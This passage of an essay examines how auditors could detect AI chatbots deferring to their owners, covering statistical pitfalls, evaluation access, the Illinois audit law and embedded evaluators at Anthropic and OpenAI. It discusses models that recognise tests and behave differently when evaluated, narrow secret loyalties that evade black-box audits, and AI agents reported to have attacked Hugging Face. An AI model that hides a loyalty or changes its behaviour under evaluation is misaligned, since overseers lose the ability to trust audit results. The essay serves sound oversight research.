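| | Old instructions | New instructions |
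|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 38% |
| New model | 42% | 55% |

The share rises by 25 points. The new instructions alone account for 8 and the new model alone for 12. The other 5 appear only when the two are combined, because the new model responds more strongly to the new instructions. Researchers can't separate the effects this way for a court, since nobody can make this year's appointees decide the same cases under the last president. They can do it for an AI system only while the company keeps the old model running, and they can no longer repeat Timoneda's comparison of two Grok versions.

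### One owner and one model

Many AI systems have only ever had one principal. Musk has controlled xAI since he founded it, so auditors have no earlier owner to compare him with and have to use changes in what he says he wants instead. These changes happen more often than elections, but they are vaguer, and they often come just after he sees an answer he dislikes.

Regression to the mean can make a chatbot seem to have been adjusted after a complaint. Suppose Musk would dislike 30% of Grok's answers to some question. A user posts one of those answers, Musk complains, and a reporter asks the question again the next morning. There is a 70% chance that Musk would not dislike the new answer, even if xAI has changed nothing. To rule this out, auditors need many answers from before the complaint, so they have to ask the chatbot a long list of questions routinely and hope that some become controversial.

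Systems that governments use are more promising in this respect. ICE has used its risk tool under Obama, Trump and Biden, and a program that handles benefits claims may easily outlast several ministers.

An auditor can also read too much into a large number of decisions. With a million answers from each of two periods, the margin of error on a change in a rate is only about 0.14 percentage points. The auditor then knows almost exactly how much the model's answers changed, but is no closer to knowing why, because anything else the company altered in the same update affected all the answers. Those answers also come from a single decision-maker, whereas Blasingame and colleagues had 335 judges, who differed in their politics, their past jobs and the cities where they worked.

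The sample size for the broader claim that AI models follow their owners is the number of owners, so asking each model more questions doesn't enlarge it. Suppose five developers' owners have known political views, and each model is equally likely to lean either way. The probability that all five models lean their owner's way by chance is 1 in 32, and the probability that at least four do is about 19%. The developers are also not fully independent, since they train on much of the same text.

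A single model also has no peers to compare it with, whereas researchers can compare immigration judges who draw cases from the same pool. A company can create an equally good comparison by randomly assigning its users to one of two versions of a chatbot, but outsiders seldom know who got which version.

### No career to protect

An auditor can't apply tests based on reappointment, retirement and punishment to a deployed model, because it has no salary, term of office or next job to vary. The auditor could write a threat of replacement into the prompt, but the model's reaction would show only how it responds to that text. The closest thing to a career incentive is the grader's score, but training on those scores ends before the audit begins.

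The people who run or use the model do have careers. An engineer who edits a system prompt may fear the owner, and an ICE officer who rejects a detention recommendation may worry about his supervisor. Outsiders could apply the career tests to these people if they knew who made each decision and when. For example, an auditor could check whether engineers made more edits that suited the owner in the months after he fired a colleague. xAI claims that an employee added the instruction protecting Musk and Trump without asking anyone. That would be an edit of this kind, but a list of Grok's answers can't confirm the claim.

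### Obedience is normal

A judge who decides an individual case on a private instruction from the Attorney General acts wrongly, at least under the regulations in Accardi's case, whereas a chatbot that follows its operator's private instruction is working as designed. A chatbot that ignored its system prompt would be faulty. Finding that a model follows instructions is therefore not, by itself, evidence of wrongdoing.

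Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only the bank's own accounts, and a ministry tells a model that decides benefit appeals to refuse borderline ones. Both models might follow their instructions in 95% of cases. Most people would object only to the ministry's instruction, because applicants are entitled to a decision under the published rules and the instruction secretly changes those rules. The compliance rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor also has to find out, as with judges, whether the influence was permitted and declared.

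Judges have to obey lawful directives too, but they work under rules that limit that obedience, and most chatbots don't. When a model takes over a job that legally requires independent judgement, such as deciding appeals, auditors can reasonably hold it to the same standard as the official it replaced. For a general chatbot, they have to rely on whatever the company has promised. If the company promised a non-partisan assistant, auditors can hold it to that, but they have much less to object to if it advertised a political slant.

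### Loyalty that seldom shows

Some loyalties affect only a few decisions. A court that defers to the government in 1% of its cases can look independent in the full record, and so can a model that favours someone only in particular circumstances. With officials, researchers usually have some idea where to look, because a judge has a party registration, former employers and a president who appointed her. A model could favour its owner, a customer, a government, or an employee who tampered with it, and it has no personal history that would narrow the list.

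Rarity alone makes such loyalties hard to find. If a model favours someone in one of every 10,000 conversations, an auditor who samples 3,000 at random has a 74% chance of seeing no example. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 conversations, and the auditor must still recognise any example that appears. Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) that auditors who did not know whom a model favoured could rarely tell it from an ordinary model.

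A clean result from general political questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has no narrow loyalty. Auditors can do better by listing the people and organisations that would plausibly gain and testing each one against a matched alternative. But 50 possible principals and 20 topics make 1,000 tests, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

### Systems that recognise a test

Judges rarely know which of their cases a researcher will later study, but a model receives the auditor's questions directly, and those questions may look like a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced language models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. Their benchmark measures how reliably each model does this and how recognisable each test is, so that auditors can compare a planned test with real conversations before relying on it.

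Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If both Claude models in Finke and Casper's study answered every question in the design, they gave 10,300 answers, of which the 23 suspicious answers would be about 0.2%. This figure is a minimum, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

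Suppose an instruction shifts a model's decisions by 10 points in ordinary use, but the model recognises half of an auditor's questions as tests and answers those as if it had no such instruction. The auditor will measure a shift of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point shift takes roughly four times as many questions as detecting a 10-point shift, and the estimate will still be half the true size. If the model recognises nearly every question, the auditor will find no shift, and a larger sample will just narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

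The best check is to compare a model's test answers with its answers to similar questions in real conversations. Without that comparison, researchers have to assume that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure results mean much outside the settings where a model was tested.

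### Is questioning from outside enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond seeing a model's outputs. Access to the model's internals lets them search more thoroughly for inputs that cause bad behaviour, study how the model arrives at its answers, and train copies of it further to see what emerges. Access to documents and data about its training and deployment lets them examine how the company built it and ask better questions.

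*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit, the same methods work on any kind of model, and the company avoids the risks of handing over its internals. Casper and colleagues can accept this minimum and still hold that black-box access is not enough. The two papers differ mainly on when an auditor needs deeper access. Casper and colleagues want it for any rigorous audit, while the other paper examines which situations require it.

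However, the paper goes too far in describing the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor gets the same model, instructions and treatment as the public, which a test through an API may not provide.

The most useful access for detecting deference depends on how an owner's wishes reach the chatbot. If they come through the system prompt, a dated copy of the prompt is more informative than the model's internals. If they come through training, the prompt may look entirely neutral, and an auditor needs the training data, the grader's scoring rules or the model's internals.

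Black-box audits have the advantage of needing nobody's permission. The New York Times tested Grok without an agreement with xAI. Deeper access usually comes with conditions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but its communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

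### Matching the access to the problem

No single record would solve all of these problems.

| Problem | Access that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The principal builds the model | Training data and the grader's scoring rules | Why the company chose them |
| Updates replace the model | A dated log of versions, with old versions kept available | Changes from before the log began |
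| Instructions are secret | Published system prompts with dates | Whether the published text is complete, and what training added |
| Test questions differ from real ones, or the model recognises them | Individual outputs from ordinary use, without personal details | What the model would have answered under other instructions |
| The system has had only one principal | Replay access, with control of the prompt | What a new owner would do by retraining the model |
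| Loyalty is rare or conditional | Training data and the model's internals | Whether today's methods would find it |

A dated log of instructions is probably the easiest of these to provide. It would contain each version of the prompt, the time it took effect, the model it applied to and the person who approved it. An auditor could then test the right date instead of searching for it, and could see whether an edit followed a complaint from the owner. Individual outputs are harder to share because they contain users' private conversations. Replay access avoids this problem because the auditor supplies the cases.

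Full access to records can give auditors more material than they can analyze themselves. METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. An auditor looking for loyalty to an AI company would also have to consider whether the agents reading the records shared that loyalty.

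### Published prompts and European data

xAI's practice of publishing Grok's system prompts is the clearest example of useful voluntary access, because it made The New York Times's replay possible. But outsiders can't confirm that the published text is everything the model receives, and the published prompt did not settle why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets a national regulator require a very large platform or search engine to give approved researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to elections and public debate, so a study of whether X's feed favours its owner's politics could qualify. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. The law was written mainly for platforms and search engines, so it fits standalone chatbots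 less well.

### Illinois's audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

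According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But the text quoted by DLA Piper (2026) limits the audit to checking compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

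A chatbot that slants its answers about an election to please its owner is very unlikely to meet that definition. A more relevant requirement is that the framework explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification. An auditor might discover that an employee could secretly retrain a model. But the owner can authorise his own changes. The requirement also doesn't mention a model's instructions, and the edits that xAI blamed on its staff were to Grok's instructions.

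### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. NPR reports that six companies, including Grok's maker, also signed a White House document that month containing a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic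 can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. An audit of deference would face the same conflict, because training data and scoring methods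 are the best evidence and also valuable trade secrets.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to some of the resources its researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code and training data. Checkpoints would be particularly useful for studying deference, because an auditor could put the same questions to copies from before and after each stage of training and find where a preference for the company first appeared.

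The assessors have less access than Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

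The limits on messages and interviews matter more for deference than for most other subjects. Model checkpoints can show that a preference appeared in March, but the evidence that an executive asked for it is likely to be in a message or an employee's memory. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

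The assessors are also mostly looking for models that disobey their developers. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will search OpenAI's largest training run of its kind for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. A model that quietly favoured OpenAI because OpenAI wanted it to would not be working against its developer, so it could pass Apollo's assessment.
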